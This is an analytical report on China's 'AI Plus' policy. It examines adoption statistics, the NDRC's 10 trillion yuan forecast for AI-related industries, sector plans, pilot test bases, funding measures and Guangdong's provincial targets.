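Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told the same newspaper that manufacturers struggle to use AI on a large scale because they have strict requirements for data and reliability, their production processes vary a great deal, and the cost is often a problem. Yang does not see the quality of the AI models as the main obstacle. A factory might therefore run AI on only one of its ten production lines, and a yes-or-no count of factories using AI would not show this.

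The Xinhua article contains a similar hint. In it, Zhu Keli, the founding dean of the China Institute of New Economy, says that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics "could be the first to adopt AI applications". Any list of key industries would surely include some of these. His remark would be odd if four-fifths of their firms already relied on AI, but it makes sense if most had only tried it in a small part of the business.

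### What a survey of leading firms adds

IDC, an international market-research company, reports that more than 60% of China's leading companies had begun to bring generative AI into core business processes such as research and development, customer service and marketing. It does not give the sample size or the wording of the question. IDC also sells its research to technology companies, which have a commercial interest in evidence of growing demand.

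The 60% is still useful as a rough check because IDC asked about core processes, which is a stricter test than any use at all. IDC also looked at leading companies, which have more money and technical staff than most, so the rate for ordinary firms is probably lower. The firms that had "begun" may also include some whose projects never got past a trial. If only about 60% of leading firms had begun using AI in core processes, it is unlikely that 80% of all firms in a broad set of industries had made generative AI part of their main work.

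IDC's figure makes the strongest interpretation of the 80% hard to believe, but it doesn't refute the NDRC, whose figure presumably includes older kinds of AI. A steelworks that uses cameras to find cracks, for example, would count for the NDRC but not for IDC.

IDC also found that more than 30% of companies had trouble controlling their AI spending. Companies running small trials seldom have this problem, so some of these companies must have been using AI heavily. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. By IDC's count, token use by businesses in China grew almost twentyfold in a year.

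A penetration rate cannot show growth like that because it counts each company once, whether one employee asks a chatbot two questions a month or a team of agents handles every order. Once most companies use some AI, the rate can rise only a little further, even if they go on to use ten times as much. Chongqing's government also plans to start collecting statistics on token use, which would show more about how intensively local firms use AI. Token counts can mislead too, since an agent that fails nine times before it succeeds uses far more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try.

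## The 10 trillion yuan goal for AI-related industries

On 6 March 2026, while the NPC was in session, NDRC head Zheng Shanjie told a press conference that China's AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan (about $1.45 trillion) by 2030. Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) reported the remark in two sentences, without listing the industries, giving a figure for 2025 or explaining the method. CGTN's *China's AI-related industries will grow to over 10 trillion yuan* (2026) wrongly converted the sum to $1.4 billion, about a thousandth of the correct amount.

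The 10 trillion yuan figure is a forecast. It is neither a binding nor an anticipatory target, because the plan's indicators don't include AI. Xinhua's *China details 2026 policy mix to bolster growth and innovation* (2026), a longer report on the government's website, describes Zheng as "forecasting" it. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said at a forum later that month that the industries were "expected to exceed" 10 trillion yuan, according to China Daily's *AI Momentum to Inject More Impetus* (2026).

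### What counts as AI-related

Neither official seems to have defined the category. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) offers the best clue. It reports that "AI-related sectors" grew by more than 30% in the first half of 2026, and gives the manufacture of integrated circuits and of intelligent vehicle equipment as examples. If Zheng meant the same sectors, his category covers suppliers to AI companies and products that contain some AI. It could also include much that has little to do with AI, since many chips go into ordinary household appliances.

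In July, another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, used the same label for something much smaller. Wang said that AI-related industries had passed 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and would probably grow by more than 30% in 2026, according to the state television report *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). At 30% a year, 1 trillion yuan would grow to only 3.7 trillion by 2030. Reaching 10 trillion would require growth of 58% a year. Wang probably meant the core AI industry, the businesses that make AI products and services, which officials put at 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025.

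### The same number in the 2017 plan

The State Council's 2017 AI plan already had a 10 trillion yuan goal for AI-related industries by 2030. According to *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), the core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The goals for "related industries" in the same years were 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan.

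Zheng's figure has the same label, amount and deadline as the 2017 plan's goal, so he was probably repeating it. The core industry passed its own 2030 goal five years early. If planners had recalculated the goal for related industries using the 2017 plan's ten-to-one ratio, a core industry of 1.2 trillion yuan would already imply related industries of 12 trillion.

The match could also reflect a preference for round numbers. At the same press conference, Zheng said that traditional industries would add more than 10 trillion yuan over five years, according to GMT8 Press' *Zheng Zhajie* (2026). He also expected services to pass 100 trillion yuan and the industry around Beidou, China's satellite navigation system, to pass 1 trillion, according to the same report. These figures look like rough orders of magnitude, and it would be a mistake to read the AI figure as a new commitment.

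### Four figures that are easy to confuse with it

**The core AI industry** is the narrowest of the four. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, said the day before Zheng spoke that it had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under Li's ministry, gives the same total and puts growth at 40%. The Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) reported that the industry grew by 24% in 2024, to more than 900 billion yuan.

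CAICT also divides the industry into three segments. Applications, the segment closest to the purpose of AI Plus, made up 55% of the industry in 2025 and grew by 22%, the slowest of the three. Infrastructure made up 38% and grew by 59%, and models and frameworks made up 7% and grew by 189%. By these figures, infrastructure produced about half of the year's growth, and models and frameworks about a sixth.

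*今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (Wang and Cao, 2026) reports that the ministry estimates the core AI industry at more than 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. If the second half matched the first, the year's total would be about 25% above 2025. The 2025 total appears to be 1.2 trillion yuan, which officials still quote as the current size, as CCTV's *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (2026) did on 2 December.

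The half-year figure also suggests that officials use the "scale" of an industry to mean its sales, since a total that builds up over the year is much more likely to be sales than the value of companies. English reports often say that the industry "was valued at" some amount, which sounds like the price of its companies. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) likewise described the old plan's core goal as annual revenue.

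City totals look high compared with the national total. The Shanghai government reported more than 550 billion yuan for 2025 in *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). That would leave about 650 billion of the national total for the rest of the country, including Beijing and Guangdong. The Beijing government aims for more than 550 billion in 2026, according to its *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). The cities probably count more kinds of business than CAICT does.

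The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which is also affiliated with the industry ministry, uses almost the same name, **"AI core sector"**, for a category four times as large. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports CCID's revenue estimate of 4.77 trillion yuan for 2025 and its forecast of 12.6 trillion yuan for 2030. CCID's full term, "core industries for smart economy", is very similar to one in the 2025 Opinions, which call for these industries to grow rapidly by 2027 but don't give an amount.

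The gap between the two institutes' figures must come mostly from differences in what they count. In January 2026 a CCID research group itself quoted the ministry's much lower figure for the core AI industry, which was then above 900 billion yuan. CCID's later survey of ten promising fields in the smart economy even includes new materials for computing chips.

**The six emerging pillar industries** are integrated circuits, aviation and aerospace, biomedicine, the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), new types of energy storage, and intelligent robots. Zheng said at the same press conference that they would also pass 10 trillion yuan in 2030, up from nearly 6 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging pillar industries to surpass 10t yuan in 2030* (2026). Chips and intelligent robots probably belong to both of his 10 trillion yuan categories, so adding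 the two figures would probably count them twice.

Beijing Business Today's *“十五五”末新兴支柱产业产值有望超10万亿元* (2026) reported that another NDRC official, Ren Zhongbao, said in November that the output of the six industries would "double" to more than 10 trillion yuan. Doubling nearly 6 trillion would give almost 12 trillion and require growth of about 15% a year, while passing 10 trillion would require only about 11%.

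**The core industries of the digital economy**, which also include phone makers and telecoms operators, are the only one of these categories with a target in the plan. The plan aims to raise their share of GDP from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030.

| Category | Source | Definition | Latest figure | Figure for 2030 | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related industries | Zheng (NDRC) | None published; probably includes suppliers such as chipmakers | None on a known definition | Above 10 trillion yuan | Unknown without a starting figure |
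| Core AI industry | Industry ministry and CAICT | AI infrastructure, models and applications, probably by sales | Above 1.2 trillion yuan (2025) | Above 1 trillion yuan in the 2017 plan, already passed | None needed |
| CCID's AI core sector | CCID, reported by Ma | Revenue of the "core industries for smart economy" | 4.77 trillion yuan (2025) | 12.6 trillion yuan | 21% |
| Six emerging pillar industries | Zheng and Ren (NDRC) | Output of six named industries | Nearly 6 trillion yuan (2025) | Above 10 trillion yuan | About 11% |
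| Core industries of the digital economy | The plan | Value added as a share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% | About 3% faster than GDP |

The growth rates for the yuan amounts include any inflation. For the last row, if nominal GDP grew by 4% to 5% a year, the digital industries would have to grow by 7% to 8% a year.

Zheng's forecast lacks a starting figure, and how ambitious it is depends on that figure. Reaching 10 trillion yuan from the core AI industry's 1.2 trillion would take growth of about 53% a year for five years, compared with 40% in 2025. Reaching it from CCID's 4.77 trillion would take only 16% a year. CCID's category looks like the closer match, because it is broad and close in size to the 2017 plan's projection for related industries in 2025. If so, Zheng's forecast is cautious, since CCID published a higher figure four weeks later.

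### Why 10 trillion yuan is not a share of GDP

The 10 trillion yuan goal is for revenue, whereas GDP measures value added, so dividing one by the other does not give AI-related industries' share of the economy. That calculation gives about 7% using China's 2025 GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan (NDRC, 2026), or just under 6% using 2030 GDP, if the economy grows by 4% to 5% a year in money terms.

Revenue is what a firm receives from sales. Value added is revenue minus what the firm paid other firms for parts, materials and services, and GDP is essentially the total of value added across the economy.

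Suppose a chipmaker that buys nothing from anyone else sells a chip to a camera maker for 100 yuan. The camera maker builds the chip into a camera and sells the camera to a software firm for 250 yuan. The software firm adds a program that spots scratches on car doors and sells the finished system to a car factory for 400 yuan.

The three firms have a combined revenue of 750 yuan. Their value added is 100, 150 and 150 yuan, for a total of 400 yuan, which is the price of the finished system. Combined revenue includes the chip's price three times, once in each sale. If the camera maker bought the chipmaker, combined revenue would fall to 650 yuan because the first sale would disappear, but value added would stay at 400 yuan.

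A wide category makes the problem worse. If statisticians also counted the car factory as AI-related, and it sold one car for 100,000 yuan, the revenue of AI-related industries would rise from 750 to 100,750 yuan even though the amount of AI had not changed.

CCID's figures help convert the 10 trillion yuan revenue goal into a rough estimate of value added. The AI core sector, as CCID defines it, made up 13.7% of the digital industry's revenue in 2025, which puts total digital revenue at about 35 trillion yuan. The core industries of the digital economy had value added of about 14 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5% of GDP. The two totals cover different years and may cover different industries, but they suggest about 2.5 yuan of revenue for each yuan of value added. At that ratio, 10 trillion yuan of AI-related revenue would mean roughly 4 trillion of value added, or a little over 2% of GDP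 in 2030.

Zheng probably meant revenue, though "scale" can also mean value added. If he meant value added, 10 trillion yuan would be nearly half the amount expected under the plan from all the digital economy's core industries in 2030. Even with a broad definition of AI, CCID forecasts that it will bring in only a quarter of digital revenue that year.

### What an outsider could check in 2030

The digital economy's share of GDP is the best candidate. The plan gives it a starting value and a deadline, and the National Bureau of Statistics already collects data on the sector. The bureau also has experience measuring categories that cut across ordinary industries. *The Value Added of the “Three New” Economy in 2025* (2026), published by the bureau, reports that new industries, new forms of business and new business models accounted for 18.39% of GDP in 2025.

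Outsiders would still depend on official data and would have to watch for a change of definition like the one in the carbon figures. The 2030 result might not appear until 2032, since the latest digital share available to the plan's drafters in March 2026 was for 2024. Outsiders would also learn little about AI in particular from that result.

The core industry total is the most useful measure of AI itself, because CAICT's estimates allow comparisons between years. CAICT has led the drafting of two standards, one for defining the AI sector and one for identifying AI companies. Common rules would make the total easier to check, but if they widen the category, later totals could no longer be comparable with earlier ones. The National Bureau of Statistics may be a long way from producing its own total. When it described the effects of AI Plus in October 2026, it used growth rates for existing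 sectors, such as a 10.4% rise in the value added of information and software services.

Nobody can check the 10 trillion yuan forecast unless the NDRC publishes a list of the industries and their combined size in 2025. Without such a list, officials in 2030 will be able to choose a definition of AI-related industries that brings the total to 10 trillion yuan. Under CCID's definition, the total is already almost half that amount.

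## How AI Plus is meant to reach factories, services and schools

Ministries have followed the 2025 Opinions with plans for energy, manufacturing, education, transport, consumption and other sectors, and some of these set many more countable targets than the Opinions. Most of the targets cover things officials can organise themselves, such as datasets and demonstration projects. To get ordinary firms and schools to adopt AI, the government relies on shared test centres, state-owned companies, technical standards, subsidies and loans.

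### The sector plans

CSET has translated three of the main plans into English: *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) and the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026).

| Sector | Responsible bodies | Date | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | NDRC and the National Energy Administration | 2025 | By 2027: at least 5 specialised large models in deep use, at least 10 demonstration projects, 100 typical applications, 100 technical standards |
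| Manufacturing | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other bodies | 25 December 2025 | By 2027: 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use, 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical applications, 1,000 benchmark companies |
| Education | Ministry of Education and four other bodies | 2 April 2026 | By 2030: AI education at every stage of schooling, with no figures |

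Meeting the 2027 targets would give other companies examples to copy, but a thousand agents is not many for a country with hundreds of thousands of factories. Under the manufacturing plan, benchmark companies and specialised service providers are meant to spread the technology further.

An appendix to that plan describes what AI should do in each industry. Steelmakers should use it to predict a product's properties, trace defects and adjust process settings in real time. Clothing manufacturers should use it to spot trends, fit garments virtually and monitor yarn tension. The energy plan covers equipment maintenance, forecasts of wind and solar output, and machines to replace people in dangerous jobs in coal mines and on offshore rigs.

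The education plan is broad and much harder to check. The Ministry of Education will add AI to teacher qualification exams and try to make it a common foundation course at universities. It will also promote AI for preparing lessons, marking, tutoring and analysing how teachers behave in class. The state will organise the development of AI models for each stage of schooling, partly so that provinces and universities don't waste money building similar ones.

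Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy told Xinhua that schools, hospitals and public administration should adopt AI more cautiously than mines and factories, where the benefits are easier to quantify. The transport ministry's approach looks more like the industrial plans. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that the ministry's plan includes more than 100 pilot projects in ten areas, such as automated driving and shipping.

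### Pilot bases

By December 2026 China had more than 30 national pilot bases, which are shared centres where companies test AI before using it at scale, in fields including manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. GMT8 Press' *National artificial intelligence test base landed in Jinan* (2026) compares the base for industrial software in Jinan, an eastern city, to a driving school. Companies can run and test software in simulated workshops there before using it in a factory, so they don't each have to build their own test line.

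Zhejiang Daily's *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (2026), a report from the six bases in Zhejiang province, gives an example of why such tests are useful. A robotics start-up's machine never missed an object in the laboratory but often failed to pick things up on a real production line. At the base for embodied AI in Hangzhou, robots now practise lifting, gripping and assembly under more varied conditions.

At the Zhejiang medical base, also in Hangzhou, nearly 300 senior doctors from 64 clinical specialties are setting tests for medical AI. If a company claims its software can find early stomach cancer on a scan sooner than a doctor can, a hospital needs to know whether this holds for different patients and scanners. The base also runs an online catalogue from which hospitals and companies can request models, datasets and computing power.

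Bases for services have to serve very small organisations. Zhejiang has more than 300,000 small cultural and tourism organisations, and hardly any of them could develop AI themselves. The tourism base therefore offers ready-made modules, such as audio guides and customer service, that they can combine.

Some bases have begun to produce results, while others have barely started. The medical base in Shanghai, led by Zhongshan Hospital, released nine applications in March 2026, according to City News Service's *National AI Application Pilot Base Unveils Phased Achievements to Boost Public Health* (2026). Officials launched a base for the steel industry in Nanjing only in June, to build datasets, models and testing platforms, as Reuters reported in *China launches national AI pilot base for steel industry*.

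In *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, Xu and Pan (2026) already warned that the bases had begun to resemble one another, with incomplete operating rules and no clear way to make money. They blamed weak links with industry and too little attention to what companies needed. They advised regions with little industry of their own to use a neighbour's base instead of building a full set of facilities.

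Funding is a problem even for the better-placed bases. Test equipment is expensive to run, and Zhejiang Daily reports that a base can neither rely entirely on public funds nor operate like an ordinary business. The embodied AI base is trying to attract private investors. If bases come to depend on fees, they will have a reason to favour customers who can pay, and these may not be the small firms that need the most help.

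### From the State Council to a chemical plant

The petrochemical base in Ningbo, a port city in Zhejiang, shows how one measure reaches a production line. The State Council called for national pilot bases in the 2025 Opinions, and the industry ministry and its partners included them in the manufacturing plan four months later. The plan's appendix also describes the models that chemical producers should have. These combine chemical knowledge, expert experience and production data for uses such as monitoring safety, predicting equipment failures and forecasting product quality.

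The Ningbo base sits inside the country's largest petrochemical cluster. A chemical company that works with the base gives it access to a production process and its local data. They train a model together, share the intellectual property, and divide the income by contract once the product is in use. Zhejiang Daily describes this as sharing the value of the model without trading the data, which matters to a company that doesn't want competitors to see how it runs its plant.

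The base also tests existing models in live production. Chemical plants work with flammable materials at high temperatures and pressures, so a person still controls the final operating step. A manager at the base said companies were willing to use AI but did not dare use it lightly.

The company contributes its data and access to its plant, and the base contributes facilities and expertise. The base also sells packages of models and hardware to cover its costs. The newspaper does not report prices, how the income is split or how much public money is involved. It reports that the models "clearly" raised efficiency but gives no figure and names no plant, so readers cannot check the claim.

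AI Plus reaches factories through business arrangements. The central government supplied the idea and the national name, but a chemical company, for example, still has to decide that using an AI model is worth the effort.

### State-owned enterprises as first customers

The government has more influence over central state-owned enterprises than over private firms because the Party or central government bodies appoint their leaders. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees these enterprises, which include the big oil, power, steel and telecoms groups. Under the manufacturing plan, they should experiment first and offer AI developers large-scale applications.

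SASAC has published about 100 benchmark applications for state-owned enterprises in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. Dai Xi, who heads the commission's planning bureau, told reporters in autumn 2026 that the enterprises had also compiled more than 1,000 high-quality datasets and built over 100 industry-specific models. State telecoms operators supply much of the computing power and some of the underlying models.

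China National Petroleum Corporation runs one of the larger programmes. By July 2026 it was using its Kunlun model in 152 applications, from exploration and refining to finance, People's Daily Online reported. The number of applications is a poor measure of their importance, since one might control a refinery unit and another might summarise reports.

State-owned enterprises make good first customers because they have money, plenty of data and dangerous work that AI could take over. In June 2026 SASAC and the industry ministry also began a campaign to place humanoid robots in real workplaces, on a scale of ten thousand by the end of the year, according to Xinhua. But a system that suits a national oil company may be far too expensive for a private firm with 50 workers. SASAC's figures count what the enterprises have built and provide little evidence of whether anyone outside the state sector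 has copied it.

### Standards and shared data

Technical standards can help factory managers compare AI products by specifying how suppliers test models, how machines connect and what information buyers receive. In 2024 officials set a goal of more than 50 AI standards by 2026, according to China Daily's *China to formulate over 50 standards for AI sector by 2026*. China issued over 40 important national and industry standards in 2025, Zhejiang Daily reports.

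Robot makers still lack common interfaces and a complete testing system, according to Li Xingteng, who runs the embodied AI base in Hangzhou. His base is working on both, and he argues that it can be neutral because it doesn't make robots. CGTN reported that in May 2026 the market regulator added a guideline on measuring and testing AI, which the regulator described as a shift from expanding the industry to improving quality.

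Shared datasets should save companies from collecting all their data themselves. In April 2026 the industry ministry chose groups of organisations to build the first such datasets for industry, as GMT8 Press reported in *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's office has announced the list* (2026). The manufacturing plan also encourages companies to appoint chief data officers, and officials will list the data that industrial models need.

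Dataset totals are poor evidence of progress because a dataset has no standard size. The manufacturing target is 100 datasets by 2027, while SASAC already counts more than 1,000 in energy, transport, finance and low-carbon development, and the earth science base in Hangzhou has over 2,000. A factory might find a hundred well-labelled records of machine failures more useful than any of these collections.

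### Vouchers and loans

With a computing voucher, a small firm rents computing power from a data centre and the local government pays part of the bill. Model vouchers do the same for the use of AI models. The manufacturing plan encourages local governments to offer both, but it sets no amounts and provides no central money, so rich cities can afford to be much more generous than poor ones.

Vouchers also cover only part of a firm's costs. Suppose an AI project costs a small manufacturer 1 million yuan, of which 200,000 is for computing and the rest for cleaning up data, connecting machines and paying staff. A voucher for half the computing bill would save it 100,000 yuan, or 10% of the total. That could persuade a firm that was nearly ready to buy, but probably not one that has no usable data.

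In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council added two other forms of help in a joint document on new technology and productivity, which Xinhua published in full. It calls on universities and research institutes to license their inventions to small firms on "use first, pay later" terms, so that the firms bear less of the risk. It also calls for more financial support and tax relief for manufacturers that upgrade their equipment, but doesn't specify how much.

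Bank lending is much larger but less targeted at companies that want to use AI. The 3.63 trillion yuan in loans to small and medium-sized technology firms is for companies that develop technology, so a furniture maker that wants an AI inspection system would normally have to borrow as an ordinary manufacturer.

The sector plans do little to fill this gap, and AI Plus has little money set aside for users even though it is supposed to be about them. The energy plan's goal for 2027 is only to "explore" a system of financial support. The manufacturing plan relies on existing funding channels and on the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund.

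### Results from companies and mines

Chinese media have published many success stories, and the numbers nearly always come from the companies involved or from officials.

TBEA, an equipment maker, tests production schedules on a virtual copy of its transformer factory in the north-eastern city of Shenyang before trying them on real machines. Xu Linlin, a manager there, said the system had shortened product development by 21% and raised efficiency by 40%, according to Xinhua's *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries* (2026). The first figure is plausible, since simulations replace some physical trials. The second is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to output per worker, machine time or something else.

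The government's figures for the steelmaker Baowu come from SASAC's Dai, who said that an AI controller now manages a furnace from mixing the raw materials to removing the slag, and brings in tens of millions of yuan a year. Baowu's annual sales run to hundreds of billions of yuan, so the gain is tiny for the whole group. It may still be impressive if the controller runs on only one or two furnaces, but Dai did not say how many use it.

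On the Yalong River in south-west China, a state-owned power company uses AI to plan hydropower together with wind and solar. People's Daily Online reported that the system had extended forecasts of the river's flow from just over ten days to 60 days. A longer forecast would help the operator decide when to hold water back only if it is reasonably accurate, and the article has no figures on accuracy.

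Mining provides the best evidence of use beyond the trial stage. EACON, a supplier of self-driving systems, told Xinhua that more than 3,100 of its autonomous trucks were working every day in over 40 open-pit mines. That averages more than 70 trucks per mine, too many for a demonstration. The company did not report the trucks' cost savings or accident rate.

The best available figures for schools measure AI's reach rather than its effect on learning. The AI company iFlytek says that its electronic blackboards and teaching tools serve more than 50,000 schools and 130 million teachers and students. That is about 2,600 people per school, which seems high for an average, so the larger number may include people who use iFlytek's products elsewhere.

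Officials also collect success stories. The industry ministry's latest list has 285 model cases, which institutions recommended and experts reviewed, according to Haibao News' *16 Cases in Shandong Included in MIIT's List* (2026). Such a list can help a company find examples to copy, but it leaves out failures, so readers can't use it to tell how often AI projects fail.

### Why many firms hold back

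According to the industry ministry, a little over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI in the first half of 2026. Officials and researchers are fairly open about what keeps the rest from using it.

Poor data is the problem mentioned most often. Industry experts told People's Daily Online that factories had long relied on veteran technicians' knowledge, much of it never written down in a standard form. Companies also run separate computer systems that don't exchange data. The new datasets should help with common tasks, but not with the peculiarities of a single plant. Lü Miao, a researcher at a Zhejiang institute linked to Tsinghua University, suggests secure "rooms" where outside developers could work with a company's data without taking it away. The medical base in Beijing is trying to settle questions of data rights and intellectual property between hospitals and companies, according to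 the Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *From Laying a Solid Foundation to Empowerment and Efficiency Enhancement* (2026).

Another obstacle is the software that factories use to design products, control machines and manage orders. Chinese industrial software is often awkward to use and poorly suited to real factories, and the company Inspur Yunzhou is building the Jinan base to address this. Plans for the base include 20 demonstration projects. Its technical head, Shang Guangyong, told Xinhua that the aim was to take domestic software from "usable" to "easy to use and intelligent".

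Many firms also can't be sure that AI will pay for itself. Luo Zhiheng, chief economist of Yuekai Securities, said in July 2026 that China was strong in AI applications but that the business models still had to mature, according to Xinhua. Fierce price competition makes this worse, because a manufacturer with thin margins cannot afford many failed experiments. The manufacturing plan includes a promise to guide companies away from "rat race" competition but few details on how.

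The main way to reduce costs is to share resources. Liu Zhenzhong, a researcher at an NDRC institute, expects pilot bases to cut the cost of trial and error substantially, as quoted in Wallstreetcn's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动*. The Zhejiang medical base is working on a service that would let hospitals pay for AI as they use it, according to Xinhuanet's *这些展板里，藏着AI发展“下一站”的答案* (2026). Hospitals would not have to buy and maintain their own systems. Both ideas are sensible, but neither has a published record of savings yet.

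The shortage of people who understand both AI and a particular industry may take longest to fix. Several managers of the Zhejiang bases named it as a barrier. An algorithm engineer may not know why a furnace operator ignores a certain alarm, and the operator may not know what a model can learn from it. Lü proposes that mixed teams from bases and universities train people on live projects. The manufacturing and education plans both include new courses that combine AI with other subjects, but a student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, the final year of the Five-Year Plan. Until then, companies will mostly have to retrain their existing staff.

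## Guangdong's plan to rebuild its industry around AI

Guangdong, the southern province next to Hong Kong, has the largest economy of any Chinese province and is a very strong starting point for AI Plus. Its GDP was 14.58 trillion yuan in 2025, about a tenth of the national total, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *Guangdong's manufacturing sector transitions from digitalization to intelligence* (2026). It made 336,300 industrial robots that year, more than any other province and 43.5% of the country's output. Governor Meng Fanli's *Report on the Work of the Guangdong Government* (2026) gives a slightly lower share, 40%.

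The province also has an unusually dense network of suppliers. Economic Daily reported in June 2026 that about 70% of China's makers of core robot parts are in the Pearl River Delta, the area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and that they take a week on average to respond to a robot maker's needs. Taylor Ogan, who moved his investment firm from Boston to Shenzhen, said in China Daily's *Guangdong turns AI advances into affordable innovation* (2026) that start-ups there could get every component within an hour's drive.

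Such a network makes experiments cheap. The Shenzhen company Jialichuang combines circuit-board designs from many customers on one large panel, so they share the cost of setting up the machines. Nanfang Daily's *聚力先进制造，筑牢产业根基* (2026) reports that this cut the price of a prototype order from thousands of yuan to tens, with delivery in as little as 12 hours. Youibot, a robotics company that uses Jialichuang's services, took 25 days to get a humanoid robot from a sketch to its first steps. Jialichuang's chairman says a sample costs under 20 yuan in China and over 2,000 yuan abroad. He is selling the service, so he probably chose a favorable comparison, but even a much smaller gap would let local firms afford many more failed attempts.

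### The provincial documents

Guangdong had an AI policy well before the State Council issued the 2025 Opinions. The Guangdong Provincial Government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) aimed mainly to increase the province's computing power by half between 2025 and 2027. In April 2025 officials released a list of 30 kinds of AI use in manufacturing, education, healthcare and safety. One entry describes a model that links the materials and processing of small electronic parts, such as resistors and capacitors, to their performance. A factory could use it to predict the share of good parts and adjust its settings.

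A plan for AI in manufacturing came out on 21 October 2025 and runs to 2027. It supports national pilot bases in Shenzhen and Dongguan, and robot training sites in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to taibo.cn's *Guangdong* (2025).

The province's main AI Plus document dates from April 2026. Its title refers to AI "across all regions, all times, and all industries", and it lists 63 applications in seven areas, according to the Hong Kong Trade Development Council's *Guangdong Unveils Action Plan for AI-Powered Development Across All Scenarios*. Guangdong has separate areas for traditional and emerging industries, whereas the State Council has a single area for industry. Vehicles are one priority, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the province wants large-scale use of intelligent driving, building on the electric-car makers in Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

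Meng submitted Guangdong's draft five-year plan to the provincial congress on 26 January 2026, more than six weeks before the NPC approved the national one. Guangzhou's congress had approved the city's five-year plan on 21 January. Local planners could work from the Party's October 2025 recommendations without waiting for Beijing's final text. Unlike the national plan, the provincial draft has a growth target, of around 5% a year.

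Two of the most ambitious AI targets appear in neither document. Wu Hong, an official in the provincial industry department, announced them at a manufacturing conference on 9 October 2026, as reported in People's Daily Online's *広東省、2028年までに人型ロボット年産8万台超を目指す* (2026). Fu's *工业机器人产量在全国占比超四成、53条未来赛道全面铺开* (2026) describes a long-range plan for 53 new industries, including AI, humanoid robots, 6G and quantum technology.

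| Target | Deadline | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 billion yuan put into AI | 2027 | AI manufacturing plan, October 2025 |
| AI in use at more than 50% of larger manufacturers | 2028 | Wu, October 2026 |
| More than 80,000 humanoid robots a year | 2028 | Wu, October 2026 |
| More than 1,000 smart factories | 2028 | Wu, October 2026 |
| At least 3 new industries of 1 trillion yuan each, 5 of 500 billion and 10 of 100 billion | 2030 | Plan for new industries, 2026–2035 |
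| New industries of more than 10 trillion yuan in total | 2035 | Plan for new industries, 2026–2035 |

The 50% target is better defined than the national goal of 90%, because it applies specifically to manufacturers with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan. Wu did not explain how much AI a factory must use to count. The national rate for larger manufacturers was a little over 30% in the first half of 2026, so 50% by 2028 looks achievable for a province with Guangdong's advantages.

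The 10 trillion yuan goal has the same weakness as the national forecast for AI-related industries. It refers to the size of "industry and market", which is a vague term, and covers many fields besides AI.

### Who gets the money

*Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (Shenzhen Government Online, 2025) reports that the manufacturing plan includes 20 billion yuan. This is a modest sum for Guangdong, which has 76,000 larger industrial firms. Split equally, it would give each firm about 260,000 yuan, perhaps enough for a trial on one production line.

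A separate provincial fund has 100 billion yuan to invest in emerging industries in general, so AI companies have to compete for the money with makers of drugs and batteries. Like bank lending, the fund will probably favour companies that make AI over those that use it.

Factories can apply for a provincial grant, on terms that Guangdong's industry department set out in *关于开展2026年省级制造业当家重点任务保障专项资金支持推动人工智能赋能新型工业化标杆项目入库的预通知* (2025). Each applicant can normally enter one project a year and must show measurable benefits. To qualify for the 2026 grants, a company had to finish and pay for its project by 31 July 2025.

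This protects public money from projects that never work, but a small firm has to pay the whole cost upfront, with no guarantee of getting any of it back. The cut-off date also fell three weeks before the State Council completed the 2025 Opinions, so the 2026 grants can reward only companies that adopted AI before AI Plus became a full national policy.

### Adding AI to machines

In June 2026 the provincial Party committee called for a new trillion-yuan cluster of industries that combine AI with mechatronics, the mix of mechanical parts, electronics and control software found in products from air conditioners to cars. Tao Jingwen, a senior figure at Huawei, told Economic Daily that older mechatronics was about making machines obey, with a sensor picking up a signal, a controller giving an order and a motor carrying it out. With AI, he said, the machine should also be able to make decisions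 and improve.

Officials and scientists discussed the idea at a meeting in Guangzhou on 16 June. Gao Wen, head of a national laboratory in Shenzhen, argued that factories suit AI because they have clear processes, plenty of data and definite rules, Yangcheng Evening News reported. Many manufacturers are less optimistic about their own data.

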